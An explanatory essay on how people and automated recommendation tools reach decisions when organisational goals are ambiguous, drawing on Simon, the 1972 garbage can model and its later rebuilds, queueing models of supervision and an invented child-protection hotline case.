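# How people and automated recommendation tools reach decisions when goals are ambiguous

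## What a joint decision is, and what makes its goal ambiguous

A recommendation tool is software that gives a person a score, a ranking, a flag or a written proposal and leaves the formal decision to that person. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and firms use such tools. A joint decision is one whose content depends on both the tool's output and what people do with it. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article on how courts and legislators might review such uses. Many of these are probably not recommendation tools, but the number gives some idea of the scale.

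Researchers in psychology, public administration, organisation theory and law have studied joint decisions, often by asking whether people follow good advice and ignore bad advice. That question can be answered only if someone has decided what the organisation's goal is, and often nobody has.

### A call to the hotline

In an invented case, a worker on a child-protection hotline answers a call from a teacher about a six-year-old with a bruised arm and a run of absences. Her screen shows a risk score of 12 per cent, which means that if the agency closed 100 calls like this one, 12 of the children would be seriously harmed within two years. We assume the score is accurate. She has ten minutes to decide whether to send an investigator or close the call. Her agency wants to keep children safe, families intact and caseloads low, but it has never ranked these goals.

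Whether to investigate depends on how the agency weighs serious harm against the burden of an investigation, as well as on the risk score. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm if the worker closes the call, and let *H*, *F* and *W* be the weights given to that harm, to the investigation's burden on the family and to the staff time it takes. If we assume, generously, that an investigation always prevents the harm, she should send an investigator when *pH* > *F* + *W*, or *p* > (*F* + *W*)/*H*. A manager who thinks one serious injury is as bad as twenty investigations will send someone whenever the score is above 5 per cent. A colleague who thinks it is only as bad as five will wait until the score passes 20 per cent. At 12 per cent, they would give the worker opposite instructions even though they agree on the score.

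A better tool might change the 12 to a 9 or a 15, and they would still disagree. Greater accuracy helps by moving more calls outside the range of 5 to 20 per cent, and a perfect score, always 0 or 100, would end the disagreement in this simple version. Without such a score, the right decision depends on how the aims are ranked, which the score does not include. That ranking may also change from day to day, since *W* rises when the queue is long.

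### Simon's picture: the goal comes first

The usual account of why an organisation would want such a tool goes back to Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early AI. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), explains that the classical model of choice requires people to know every alternative and its consequences, have settled preferences about those consequences, and compare them on one consistent scale. People fall far short of these requirements. Their rationality is bounded, by which Simon meant that they search for options one after another and stop at the first that meets their level of aspiration, which he called satisficing. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, so a hotline worker with ten minutes and a full queue will presumably settle for less than she would on a quiet morning.

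Simon described the tools of management science as decision aids that had to make or recommend decisions with the data and computing power available. Their designers could simplify the problem until they could compute an optimum, or keep a more realistic model and accept a good-enough answer. In an example from his own work, a factory facing uncertain orders can hold buffer stock or keep changing its output and workforce, all of which cost money. If the planner assumes that every cost is quadratic, the best decision rule is linear, and the planner needs only the expected value of future sales, not the rest of the probability distribution. Because the model simplifies the factory's situation, its optimal rule is at best satisfactory in practice.

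The goal in the factory example is already clear, which is to keep costs low. In an essay on the kinds of rationality, Simon defined behaviour as substantively rational when it suits the achievement of "given goals" under given constraints, so the goal comes from outside the calculation. When the goal is given in this way, the tool supplies the information and computing power that people lack.

*Making Choices Rational*, an article on ideas shared by organisation theory and AI research, lists six assumptions behind this picture: individuals make decisions, they weigh consequences, they are solving a problem, efficiency is the measure of a good decision, decisions lead to action, and the decision-maker benefits. The article finds much the same assumptions in vendors' advertising and in the introduction of Danish tools that calculate the risk of child abuse, which were expected to process more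 information and speed up assessments.

Several of the six may not hold at the hotline. The worker may end the call because her ten minutes are up, leaving the problem unresolved. An order to investigate may sit in a queue. The garbage can model, a theory from 1972, starts from observations like these. It holds that decisions arise when problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing happen to meet.

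*Making Choices Rational* also argues that Simon takes rationality as an unquestioned premise. This seems only half fair, because his lecture contains one of the best cases against treating the goal as given. In 1934–5 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two heads appeared to agree on the programme's purpose and were not obviously fighting over territory, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return on each. They couldn't do this because no one could measure what a dollar of either produced, and the two men had incompatible ideas of the product. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where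 children played together under adult guidance.

When people cannot connect an organisation's goal to particular actions, they judge actions against a lesser goal that they can connect to them. Simon called this subgoal identification. Nothing uniquely determines which lesser goal people pick. The choice depends on their knowledge, experience and position, and Simon added that self-interest and the wish for power can also influence it. He and a colleague later gave executives the same business case to read. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

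A recommendation tool has a built-in subgoal, which is its target variable, the measurable quantity it predicts. In the invented case, the target variable is serious harm within two years. Someone chose that variable and decided to leave out family separation and staff hours.

### Four kinds of ambiguous goal

An organisation's goals are ambiguous when they are vague, conflicting or unranked, so that there is no agreed standard for identifying the best option. The most useful breakdown is in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005), which treats ambiguity as the leeway a goal leaves for interpretation. It distinguishes four types and, unusually for the time, measures each from documents.

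Mission comprehension ambiguity is the leeway people have in understanding and explaining a mission. If the hotline agency's mission is "to foster resilient family ecosystems", two new recruits could explain it in different ways. Chun and Rainey measured this ambiguity by applying a readability formula, the Gunning Fog Index, to mission statements. The index measures how hard the prose is to read, not how clear the purpose is, so an agency could score well with a short, plain and empty sentence.

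Directive ambiguity concerns how an agency turns its mission into instructions. Suppose a statute requires the agency to act when a child is at "substantial risk" but doesn't define the phrase. Someone then has to write rules to determine whether a bruise and six absences qualify. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) explains that the measure of directive ambiguity is the pages of rules an agency has issued divided by the pages of law it administers, because vaguer laws need more rules.

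Evaluative ambiguity is difficulty in telling whether the agency is succeeding. The hotline can count calls answered within ten minutes far more easily than children who are safer as a result. Chun and Rainey measured this ambiguity as the share of each federal agency's performance indicators that were subjective or measured workload, rather than objective indicators of results. This is probably the most robust of the measures. Lee reports that a second coder's scores for 20 agencies correlated at 0.91 with the originals, and that the scores also correlated at 0.52 with the low marks for clarity that government auditors gave 24 agencies' plans.

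Priority ambiguity is leeway in ranking several goals, and it is the hotline worker's main difficulty. The measure for it is weaker because it combines the number of long-term goals with the number of annual targets, so three compatible goals get the same score as three conflicting ones.

Jung (2009), a dissertation on the goals of US federal programmes, summarises a companion study in which Chun and Rainey compared these measures with four aspects of performance as perceived inside agencies: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Directive and evaluative ambiguity were associated with worse ratings on all four. Priority ambiguity was associated with worse ratings only for managerial effectiveness, and an obscure mission was associated with better ratings on two of the four. The count of goals is a crude measure of priority ambiguity, so its limited association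 with performance is weak evidence that ranking goals doesn't matter.

Staff may not notice that their goals are ambiguous. Jung cites surveys in which government managers rated their organisations' goals as clear and measurable, and on average their ratings were no lower than those of managers in private firms. Scholars may exaggerate how vague public goals are, but the Milwaukee administrators would presumably also have rated their goal as clear, because each had his own playground in mind.

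Goals are sometimes vague on purpose. Legislators often need loose wording to assemble a majority, as Jung notes, and clearer goals produce more conflict because they threaten the territory of more of the parties involved. Lee compared 115 federal agencies and found that those with more attention from Congress, the president and the media tended to have higher evaluative and priority ambiguity. The attention may not cause the ambiguity, since contested aims may themselves attract attention. The finding also may not apply to local child protection hotlines, although failures in child protection attract press coverage too.

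Giving each aim to a separate body might remove the ambiguity, but keeping the aims together can still be the better design. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model of agencies with competing missions, ambiguity about priorities does damage, but the tasks under those missions may need coordination, and that need grows as the ambiguity becomes more debilitating. A visit to the six-year-old's home, for example, lets the agency both protect the child and learn whether the family can stay together.

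### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing what to want

Uncertainty about facts is different from ambiguity about goals, though people in a meeting can easily confuse the two. One way to tell them apart is to ask what evidence would settle the argument. Better data could settle whether the 12 per cent should be 9, but not how many investigations it is worth making to prevent one injury. A worker who knew for certain that a child would suffer neglect but no injury would still have to decide how much neglect justifies breaking up a family.

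Jung, following earlier work on policy, also distinguishes ambiguous goals from ambiguous means. Means are ambiguous when the necessary technique does not exist, when the setting is too complex to tell which tools will work, or when several organisations are unsure of their roles. An agency can face all of these problems and still have clear goals.

In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) use the clarity of goals as one of four criteria for dividing authority between people and AI in companies, alongside routine, consequences and the range of possible solutions. Their example of a clear goal is finding the cheapest vendor, and their example of an ambiguous one is improving workers' health. They argue that AI systems struggle to act without a measurable goal, and that human intuition can help to clarify the task. This is plausible, but it is a position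 paper, and it doesn't test the argument on an ambiguous goal, since it classes the goals in both of its worked examples, paint inspection and the siting of a factory, as clear. In practice, a tool with a measurable target will also keep producing scores whether or not the organisation has agreed that the target is what it wants.

### Who is watching

Supervision means that people with authority over a decision process watch and correct it. At the hotline, this work might be split among four parties. A shift supervisor can reverse any call but reads very few. The data office checks the score's accuracy every month but has no say over calls. The vendor can change the model but does not know what happened to the families. A judge sees only the cases that reach court. This supervision is diffuse, meaning that several people or bodies share the watching but none has both the duty and the means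 to correct a decision. Each can reasonably assume that another is doing it. Part of what is lost is what Caputo calls "responsibility scrutability", which is whether outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action.

Laws and policy papers call supervision "oversight", or "human oversight" when people supervise a machine. The word also means a failure to notice, which is its meaning in the garbage can model. In that model, a decision by oversight is a choice that people make quickly with no problem attached to it, so a hotline could make many decisions by oversight while having very little supervision.

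Four more terms describe what people do with a tool's output. Automation bias is following the output when other available information shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the worker closes the call because the score is low, even though the teacher has just mentioned a sibling who isn't in the records. Algorithm aversion is giving the tool's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, perhaps after seeing it make one mistake. Selective adherence is following advice more when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, the worker might accept high scores for families she distrusts and explain them away for others. An override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not the reasons are good.

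Automation bias and algorithm aversion both assume a standard of correctness, which an ambiguous goal may not provide. Suppose the agency's software recommends closing every call with an estimated risk below 20 per cent, and a worker sends an investigator to one at 12 per cent. The log records an override. The worker may trust the estimate completely and reject only the threshold, so an analyst who calls the override aversion could be wrong. The threshold depends on how to weigh injuries against investigations, a judgement her managers never made openly.

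### What each kind of evidence can show

Organisation theory and computer simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, such as an organisation that keeps making choices without agreed goals, but not that any real office works that way.

Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on cause, because the researcher can change the advice and keep everything else the same. But the researcher usually needs a known answer to score participants' decisions, and supplying one removes the ambiguity in the goal. Participants also have no caseload and no supervisor who will remember their decisions.

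Fieldwork can reveal that two officials are using the same word for different things, as it did in the Milwaukee study. Simon admitted that such studies are slow and expensive, that their methods were primitive and that organisations are reluctant to let researchers in. Jung repeats the long-standing complaint that results from a few cases generalise poorly to other settings.

Records from deployed systems cover thousands of decisions with real stakes, but they typically show only the score and the final choice, not the reasoning in between. Simon made a similar point about economics when he argued that demand curves slope downward whether consumers maximise or follow a much cruder rule, so the slope is poor evidence of maximising. In the same way, high agreement between workers and scores could come from trust, from haste, or from people reaching the same view on their own. The records also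 don't show the outcome of the choice not made, such as what would have happened to the six-year-old if the worker had closed the call.

Official inquiries can often obtain internal documents and testimony that no researcher would get, so they are the best source on who was supposed to be watching. But they usually begin after something has gone badly wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often the same arrangements work well, and their witnesses have reputations to protect.

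## The garbage can model: how choices get made without agreed goals

The hotline agency has never ranked its aims, but it still hires staff, passes a budget and signs contracts. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, set out to explain how organisations do this. They drew on seven studies of universities, described the process in words and then wrote a small computer simulation of it. The description and the simulation differ, and criticism has weakened the case for the simulation much more than the case for the description, so it helps to consider them separately.

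### Organised anarchies

Cohen and colleagues used the term "organised anarchy" for an organisation with three features. Its preferences are problematic, meaning they are too vague and inconsistent to rank the options. Its technology is unclear, meaning members don't understand how their own work produces results, so they rely on trial and error and on whatever seemed to work last time. Its participation is fluid, meaning people move in and out of decisions depending on what else they have to do.

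The hotline agency has all of these features. Its aims are unranked, nobody knows how much safer an investigation makes a child, and different people attend its policy meeting from month to month. Problematic preferences and unclear technology are close to what Jung calls ambiguous goals and ambiguous means. Fluid participation is the new element. If no agreed standard identifies the best option, the result may depend on who was free to attend the meeting.

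Cohen and colleagues expected any organisation to show these features some of the time, and public bodies and universities to show them most visibly. They claimed only that their theory would describe part of what almost any organisation does. This modest claim makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can say that any orderly decision falls outside that part.

### Four streams and a rubbish bin

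Cohen and colleagues replaced the usual sequence, from problem to options to choice, with four streams that flow more or less independently. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organisation, from pay and promotion to family troubles and the day's news. Solutions are things that somebody can already offer. Participants come and go. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as whether to sign a contract or whom to appoint to a post.

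The stream of solutions is the most unusual part, because it lets an answer exist before anyone has the problem. The 1972 paper describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", rather than just something an organisation discovers when its payroll office needs one. Presumably a salesman does the looking, or a department that already owns the machine and wants a use for it. Later writers have applied the idea to data scientists and AI.

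In the garbage can model, a choice opportunity is a can into which people throw problems and solutions. The mixture in the can depends on which other cans are available, how they are labelled, what people want to get rid of at the time and how soon someone empties it.

Suppose the hotline agency has to replace a shift supervisor. Staff want better cover at night, a manager worries that shifts screen calls differently, and the union has a grievance about promotions. All three complaints could become attached to the appointment. If the panel works through them and finds a candidate and a rota that settle them, it decides by resolution. If it appoints someone in the first week, before anybody has connected the complaints to the post, it decides by oversight. Or the panel may be stuck for two months until the director announces a reorganisation. If everyone then takes their complaints to the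 reorganisation and the panel appoints someone the next day, it decides by flight. The agency gets a supervisor in all three cases, but only resolution deals with the complaints.

### The rules of the simulation

The simulation runs for 20 periods with 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision makers. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first 10 periods, in an order the researchers randomly generated beforehand.

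The ten decision makers together have 5.5 units of energy per period. The program multiplies this by a solution coefficient of 0.6, which stands for the quality of the available solutions, so effective energy is at most 3.3 units per period, or 66 over the whole run. Each problem needs 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one, so solving all twenty takes 22, 44 or 66 units. In principle there is always enough energy, but the problems all arrive in the first half of the run. Under a moderate load, each of those periods brings 4.4 units of new work and at most 3.3 units of effective energy, so a backlog builds up.

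Three rules govern what happens next:

1. The organisation makes a choice once the effective energy spent on it at least equals the summed requirements of the problems attached to it at that moment.
2. Each decision maker works on one choice per period. Among the choices open to them, they pick the one that was nearest to decision at the end of the previous period, meaning the one with the smallest gap between energy required and energy spent.
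3. Each problem attaches itself to one choice per period, and picks it in the same way.

With three moderate problems attached, the choice of who fills the supervisor's post needs 6.6 units of energy. If three people are eligible to work on it, each with 0.55 units, together they add 3 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.99 units a period and would need seven periods to finish. After two periods they have spent 1.98 units. If all three problems then move to a different choice, the requirement falls to zero and the organisation makes the appointment at once, without having solved any of the problems.

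Two tables of ones and zeros control access to choices. The decision structure shows which choices each decision maker may work on, and the access structure shows which choices each problem may attach to. Each table can take three forms. In an open structure ("unsegmented" in the paper), every decision maker or problem has access to every choice. In a hierarchical structure, only the most important decision makers or problems have access to the most important choices, while all of them have access to the least important choice. In a specialised structure, each decision maker has access to only one choice, or each choice is open only to its own two problems.

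Cohen and colleagues also varied how the energy was distributed, giving important people less energy than others, the same amount, or more. Three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three distributions of energy make 81 kinds of organisation. They ran each with four combinations of entry orders, for a total of 324 runs.

The program represents goal ambiguity by leaving goals out. Its choices contain no options, its decision makers do not prefer one result to another, and no variable records whether a choice was a good one. It also has no stream of solutions, only the solution coefficient, which stays at 0.6 throughout. The runs therefore provide no evidence for or against the remark about computers looking for questions, which belongs to the verbal description of the model.

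### Many choices, few solved problems

On average, the simulated organisation made 9.0 of its 10 choices but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Only 40 per cent of the choices it made solved any problem, and the rest were made by flight or oversight. The 40 per cent figure is slightly generous because it includes choices where some problems fled and the choice solved the rest.

The share of choices that resolved problems varied with the load and with the access structure:

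| Load | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialised access does best because a problem that may attach to only one choice cannot move to another. But it can also cause delay. If staff may raise the lack of night cover only at the annual staffing review, the complaint goes unconsidered for the rest of the year. The researchers call this problem latency, and restricting which choices a problem could attach to usually increased it. Restricting which decision makers could work on a choice tended to reduce latency, but unsolved problems then spent longer attached to choices, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of conflict. No structure kept both latency and the time unsolved problems spent attached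 to choices low.

The most extreme organisation combined open access for problems with specialised decision makers. It made nearly every decision put to it and used little of its staff's energy, but solved almost none of its problems. It would still look successful if judged by the number of cases closed.

Decision makers and problems also tended to move together from choice to choice, because both go to the choice closest to being decided. Decision makers therefore keep working on the same problems in new settings, mostly without result.

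Where either structure was hierarchical, the organisation made 86 per cent of its important, early-arriving choices by flight or oversight. The figure was 65 per cent for important choices that arrived late, and between 54 and 60 per cent for unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues connected this to the way important choices in large organisations often seem simply to happen. But "important" has a narrow meaning in the program, which doesn't represent stakes. Under hierarchical access, the most important choice admits two problems and the least important admits all twenty, so an important choice is more likely to have no problems attached when someone gets to it. The result suggests that choices few problems can reach will often go through unexamined, but whether few problems can reach high-stakes choices depends on the organisation.

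The researchers also applied the model to American universities, assigning a load and a structure to each of four types. When money became tight, the share of choices that resolved problems in large, rich universities fell from 68 to 21 per cent, then recovered to 65 per cent as hard times continued. As a joke about how leaders get credit, they predicted magazine articles about presidents who had guided such universities back to peace and progress. But none of these figures came from actual universities, and the results are erratic. In small, rich colleges, the share went from 100 per cent to zero and back to 100.

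### A crowd moving in step

Nearly thirty years later, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the simulation in *Recycling the Garbage Can* and found that its agents all moved together. They concluded that the simulation was incompatible with the verbal theory, that the theory was a poor foundation for scientific progress, and that the programme needed a fundamental overhaul.

The cause is the rule for choosing where to go. In an open structure, all ten decision makers compare the same gaps, so they all go to the same choice. The problems use the same figures and go there too. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain that when problems leave a choice they all leave together, so the organisation is never left with a smaller, easier set to solve. The decision makers leave in the same period, but the program keeps the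 energy they have already spent, so it can then record a decision on a choice that has no problems and no people. In the program, people and problems move together from choice to choice, whereas the verbal description has people, problems and solutions meeting by chance.

Other researchers who rebuilt the program found similar trouble. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, found that decision makers under an open structure, and occasionally problems, moved together. In 2015 he published a closer reconstruction, made by converting the original Fortran code to run in a spreadsheet. Here too, some choices were made with no decision maker present. The code also gave every choice an energy requirement before any problem had attached to it, perhaps to prevent this. The Fortran listing in the 1972 appendix sets that requirement at 1.1 units, the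 energy needed for one light problem.

Inamizu also found that the original program failed to detect the three decision styles. The ten summary statistics in the 1972 appendix include unmade choices and unsolved problems, but no count of resolutions, oversights and flights. The best-known results, the 40 and 86 per cent figures, must therefore come from a further reading of the run histories, which makes them harder to check than the 1.0 and the 12.3. They may still be right. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, had considerable difficulty reconstructing the program but eventually obtained what they call an almost perfect replica, which they judged partly by the share of choices made through flight and oversight.

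Johan Olsen answered the critics on behalf of the original three in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2001). He complained that they had a narrow idea of what counts as valuable political science, and that their rescue plan was alien to the spirit of the work. He also defended the lockstep. According to Fioretti and Lomi's summary, the model's designers chose it because it conveys how members of an organisation keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi point out that this is a large concession. If the designers built the repeated meetings into the program, they cannot also present them as a result of running it.

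Another defence gives up the simulation but keeps the imagery. Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science*, quotes the view that the critics put extraordinary effort into destroying some illustrative models because they could not effectively attack the core idea, that problems and choices are only loosely connected. Most people who cite the garbage can paper do cite it for that idea. But as Knudsen and colleagues note, the verbal theory is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour that it predicts little, and the simulation was the part that made predictions.

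### What survives in rebuilt models

Fioretti and Lomi built a version in which participants, opportunities, solutions and problems actually meet by chance as they move at random over a grid. If a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the result is a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it if their ability, multiplied by the solution's efficiency, exceeds the problem's difficulty. Otherwise everything on the square is stuck until the problem leaves with another opportunity. The basic set-up has 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems, and solving a problem takes at least two participants.

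Fioretti and Lomi list eight conclusions from the 1972 model, and their simulation reproduced five of them. Most decisions were still made by oversight. Harder problems made the organisation less efficient, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, and the most important opportunities were the least likely to solve any problems. Participants also kept meeting the same problems, even though the new simulation, unlike the original, did not force them to move together. In one set of runs, about 63 per cent of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13 per cent of their encounters with opportunities.

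The other three conclusions did not hold in the rebuild. The rebuilt organisation did not solve important problems first, and the choices it missed were not concentrated among the most and least important. The results also did not support the claim that the effects of organisational structures are too tangled to separate. Restricting the access of problems had reduced the number left unsolved in the 1972 version, but hierarchical and specialised access sharply increased it in the rebuild. A manager deciding whether to restrict who can raise what, and where, would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

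Decision by oversight is common in the rebuild because it needs only three things to land on the same square, while solving a problem needs four. Fioretti and Lomi give this explanation themselves, and they found the pattern under every setting they tried. The result is robust within their model, but it is almost a consequence of random movement. People in a real agency go to the meeting where somebody will discuss their complaint, which should bring problems and choices together more often than chance would, though not necessarily produce more solutions. Fioretti and Lomi also acknowledge that their agents have no memory, cannot learn and have no preferences about what they decide.

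Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts, then built models in which people have preferences. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012) gives agents limited rationality and includes an element of chance. Behaviour can be chaotic in the short run, but the patterns of choice are predictable from how far agents' preferences conflict, what they attend to and how often they make errors. Order that comes from timing appears in only one of the three models, and only where there is also order based on preferences. If this is right, the 1972 simulation left out too much. An organisation's goals may be vague even when its members know what they want, as the two Milwaukee administrators did. The result then depends on who takes part and what they want, as well as on when they arrive.

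### Adding a supervisor

Neither the original model nor Fioretti and Lomi's version includes anyone who checks a decision before it takes effect. Glynn, Greve and Rao added such a person in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (2020). They treat the organisation as a queue in which problems arrive at random and go to whichever worker is free. This drops much of the original model, including the separate choice opportunities, but lets them calculate many of the results instead of simulating them.

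In the version with a manager, each worker has a separate queue and passes every proposed solution up for approval. Let λ be the number of problems that arrive each day, *c* the number of workers, *μ* the number of problems that one worker can solve in a day and *μ*₁ the number of solutions that the manager can approve in a day. The average time from a problem's arrival to an approved solution is then

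1/(*μ* − λ/*c*) + 1/(*μ*₁ − λ).

The first part is the time with the worker, and the second is the time with the manager. Both grow quickly as the workload approaches capacity. Glynn and colleagues conclude that approval makes solutions take longer on average and makes their timing less predictable.

An invented example shows how much of this is due to the manager. Suppose an agency receives five case reviews a day and has three caseworkers, each of whom can complete two a day. If they share one queue, a review takes 1.2 days on average. If each has a separate queue, it takes three days, because one caseworker can be idle while another has reviews waiting. Adding a manager who can approve six reviews a day to the office with separate queues brings the total to four days. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary, is 1.1 days with a shared queue, 3.0 with separate queues,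 and 3.2 with separate queues and the manager. In this example, separating the queues adds 1.8 days and most of the unpredictability, while approval adds one day. Since Glynn and colleagues compare their managed office with one that has a shared queue, their comparison exaggerates the effect of approval.

They also consider workers who skip approval for some of their cases, and conclude that this makes the organisation faster and its timing more stable. In the invented agency, if caseworkers send only half their reviews for approval and the manager's capacity stays the same, the average delay from approval falls from one day to about a seventh of a day. If the agency then halved the manager's capacity, the average delay would return to a full day.

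None of this measures whether approval makes solutions fit the organisation's goal better, which is its purpose. Glynn and colleagues justify the manager's role by arguing that workers see only a subgoal, while a manager understands the organisation's goal more completely. They acknowledge that unapproved solutions may fit that goal badly. Where the goal is ambiguous, however, the manager may not understand it any more completely than the workers do. The agency would then bear the full delay of supervision and gain only one more person's view of how to weigh injuries against investigations. That view could still be worth the delay, if only because one manager is likely to be more consistent than three caseworkers, but the queueing model cannot show whether it is.

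The same model helps explain how problems disappear when an office is busy. Glynn and colleagues let workers drop a problem that has waited too long, which they call solving it by oversight or flight. In the 1972 model, by contrast, a problem that a choice fails to solve remains in the organisation. Dropping problems makes the average time shorter and steadier, so an office that measures speed will appear to perform better. Their example is a telephone operator who seems to disconnect a slow caller by accident, and is more likely to do so if management counts calls. A hotline that reports how many calls it handles within ten minutes gives its staff the same incentive.

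### How little direct testing there is

According to Glynn and colleagues, the 1972 paper has more than 10,000 citations, but simulations have driven the research more than empirical studies have. Knudsen and colleagues also say that researchers have rarely challenged the paper on empirical grounds. Their experiment is one of the few direct tests.

Sixty-four people, in 16 groups of four, played a smaller version of the simulation on a computer. Each group played ten runs, and in each run 8 choices and 16 problems appeared over 10 periods. Players saw how much effort each open choice needed and how much it had already received before deciding where to put their own. Any player could work on any choice, while the computer moved the problems under hierarchical access.

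The groups' totals were close to the simulation's. They made 62 per cent of their choices by flight or oversight, against 60 per cent in the simulation, and solved an average of 2.98 of the 16 problems, against 2.64. Individual players matched the simulation less well. In 57 per cent of moves, they went to the choice nearest to decision, as the 1972 rule requires, but in 34 per cent they went to the one furthest from it. The 57 per cent is weak support for the rule, because a player who chooses at random between two open choices will follow it half the time.

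The result most damaging to the original model came from a further simulation in which the researchers made their computer agents move at random. The agents solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as under the original rule, and the share of flight and oversight fell to 42 per cent. Much of the original model's failure to solve problems therefore comes from everyone heading for the easiest choice, and is not an inevitable result of mixing people, problems and choices in a fluid way. This supports Bendor and colleagues' complaint about lockstep movement, although the lab players behaved enough like the original agents to get similarly poor results.

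The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of decisions under ambiguous goals, because the players' goal was clear. They were to solve as many problems as possible, and the chance of winning a prize rose with the number solved. They had no conflicting interests and no reason to disagree about what counted as success. The experiment tests how people coordinate when opportunities keep changing, which is only the fluid part of an organised anarchy.

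Evidence from real organisations is thinner and less direct. Glynn and colleagues describe a study of an open-source software project in which a core of programmers worked alongside a larger group of nomads. Hard bugs attracted fewer programmers, while bugs that already had many programmers attracted more. This resembles the model's crowding, but programmers who join a busy bug may just be going where help is useful. Many field studies use the model to interpret events. They can show that a real choice went through after its problems had moved elsewhere, but they cannot easily show how common this is. To count decisions by style, a researcher would need to know which problems people had attached to each choice and when they removed them, and few organisations record that.

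Cohen, March and Olsen, who created the model, don't seem to have been much troubled by this. Their 2012 retrospective, *“A Garbage Can Model” At Forty*, describes the main task of scholars as helping their predecessors' good ideas find new life in the imaginations of their successors. The model has done very well by that standard, but its percentages should not be used as estimates for any actual office.

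### Finding out what you want by acting

In the 1972 paper, Cohen and colleagues also considered how organisations ought to decide. If intelligent action means choosing the best way to reach a known goal, an organisation without known goals cannot act intelligently. They asked whether intelligence could be defined in a way that does not depend on knowing the goal first.

Simon had argued that people must guess at the consequences of their actions. In a 1978 essay on bounded rationality and ambiguity, James March added that they must also guess at their own future preferences, which are often vague and change partly because of what they do. On this view, an organisation can reasonably discover its goals by acting, and if it waits to act until it has ranked them, it may be waiting for knowledge it can get only from experience.

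Suppose the hotline agency runs short of investigators and sends support workers to some families instead. A year later, its staff notice that these families now ring for help before things go wrong, and realise they value this a great deal. This was never one of the agency's aims, and no planning meeting would have made it one. It seems perverse to call the agency irrational for discovering an aim this way.

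The objection is that this reasoning excuses drift. If the visits had frightened families away, the managers could have announced that they really valued low cost. An organisation that is free to choose its goal after seeing the result can always claim success, which helps staff who want to avoid blame. The families did not choose to take part while the agency worked out what it valued, and they might reasonably expect more from it.

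The garbage can simulations cannot settle this, because their agents have no preferences to discover, no memory to learn them with, or neither. The laboratory players could remember earlier runs, and the problems and choices entered in the same order in all ten, but Knudsen and colleagues found no sign that the groups improved. The players had a fixed goal, so the result does not refute March, but it does suggest that people in such a fluid setting may struggle to learn even how to reach a goal they already have. According to interviews afterwards, players kept confusing one another by changing what they did.

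March's argument is persuasive for an organisation that can tell learning from rationalising. Before the support visits begin, the hotline agency would need to write down what its managers hope for and what would make them stop. A year later, someone with the authority to end the visits would have to read the results. Without such a person, the visits could continue simply because nobody ever raised the question of stopping them at a meeting.

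## Adding a recommendation tool to the model

A recommendation tool could enter the garbage can model in three ways. It could improve the supply of solutions, which in the 1972 simulation means raising the solution coefficient above 0.6. It could control which problems reach which choices. Or it could be an extra participant with its own energy. Cohen and colleagues simulated none of these, but their rules are simple enough to work out roughly what each would change.

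### One choice, with and without a tool

The following illustration was worked by hand under the 1972 rules. The hotline agency has one open choice, the design of its night rota. Three people work on it, each contributing 0.55 units of energy per period. The choice has one problem attached, that night calls go unanswered, and solving it takes 2.2 units. At the start of period 3, somebody raises a second problem, that new staff work nights alone, which also takes 2.2 units to solve.

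Without a tool, the solution coefficient is 0.6, so the three people add 3 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.99 units per period. After two periods they have added 1.98 units, just short of the 2.2 required. The second problem then becomes attached to the rota and raises the requirement to 4.4. They pass that figure in period 5, with 4.95 units, and the new rota solves both problems.

If a tool proposes better rotas and raises the coefficient to 0.9, the same three people add 1.485 units per period and reach 2.97 in period 2. The agency then adopts a rota, which solves the first problem and closes the choice. The second problem arrives after the choice has closed, so the agency solves half as many problems as it did without the tool, though it decides three periods sooner.

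The other two kinds of tool have the same effect on the second problem, for different reasons:

| | Effective energy per period | Choice made in | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.99 | Period 5 | 2 |
| Better solutions (coefficient 0.9) | 1.485 | Period 2 | 1 |
| Gate that keeps out the second problem | 0.99 | Period 3 | 1 |
| Extra participant (0.55 units) | 1.32 | Period 2 | 1 |

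An agency that counted decisions and measured how long they took would consider every one of these tools a success.

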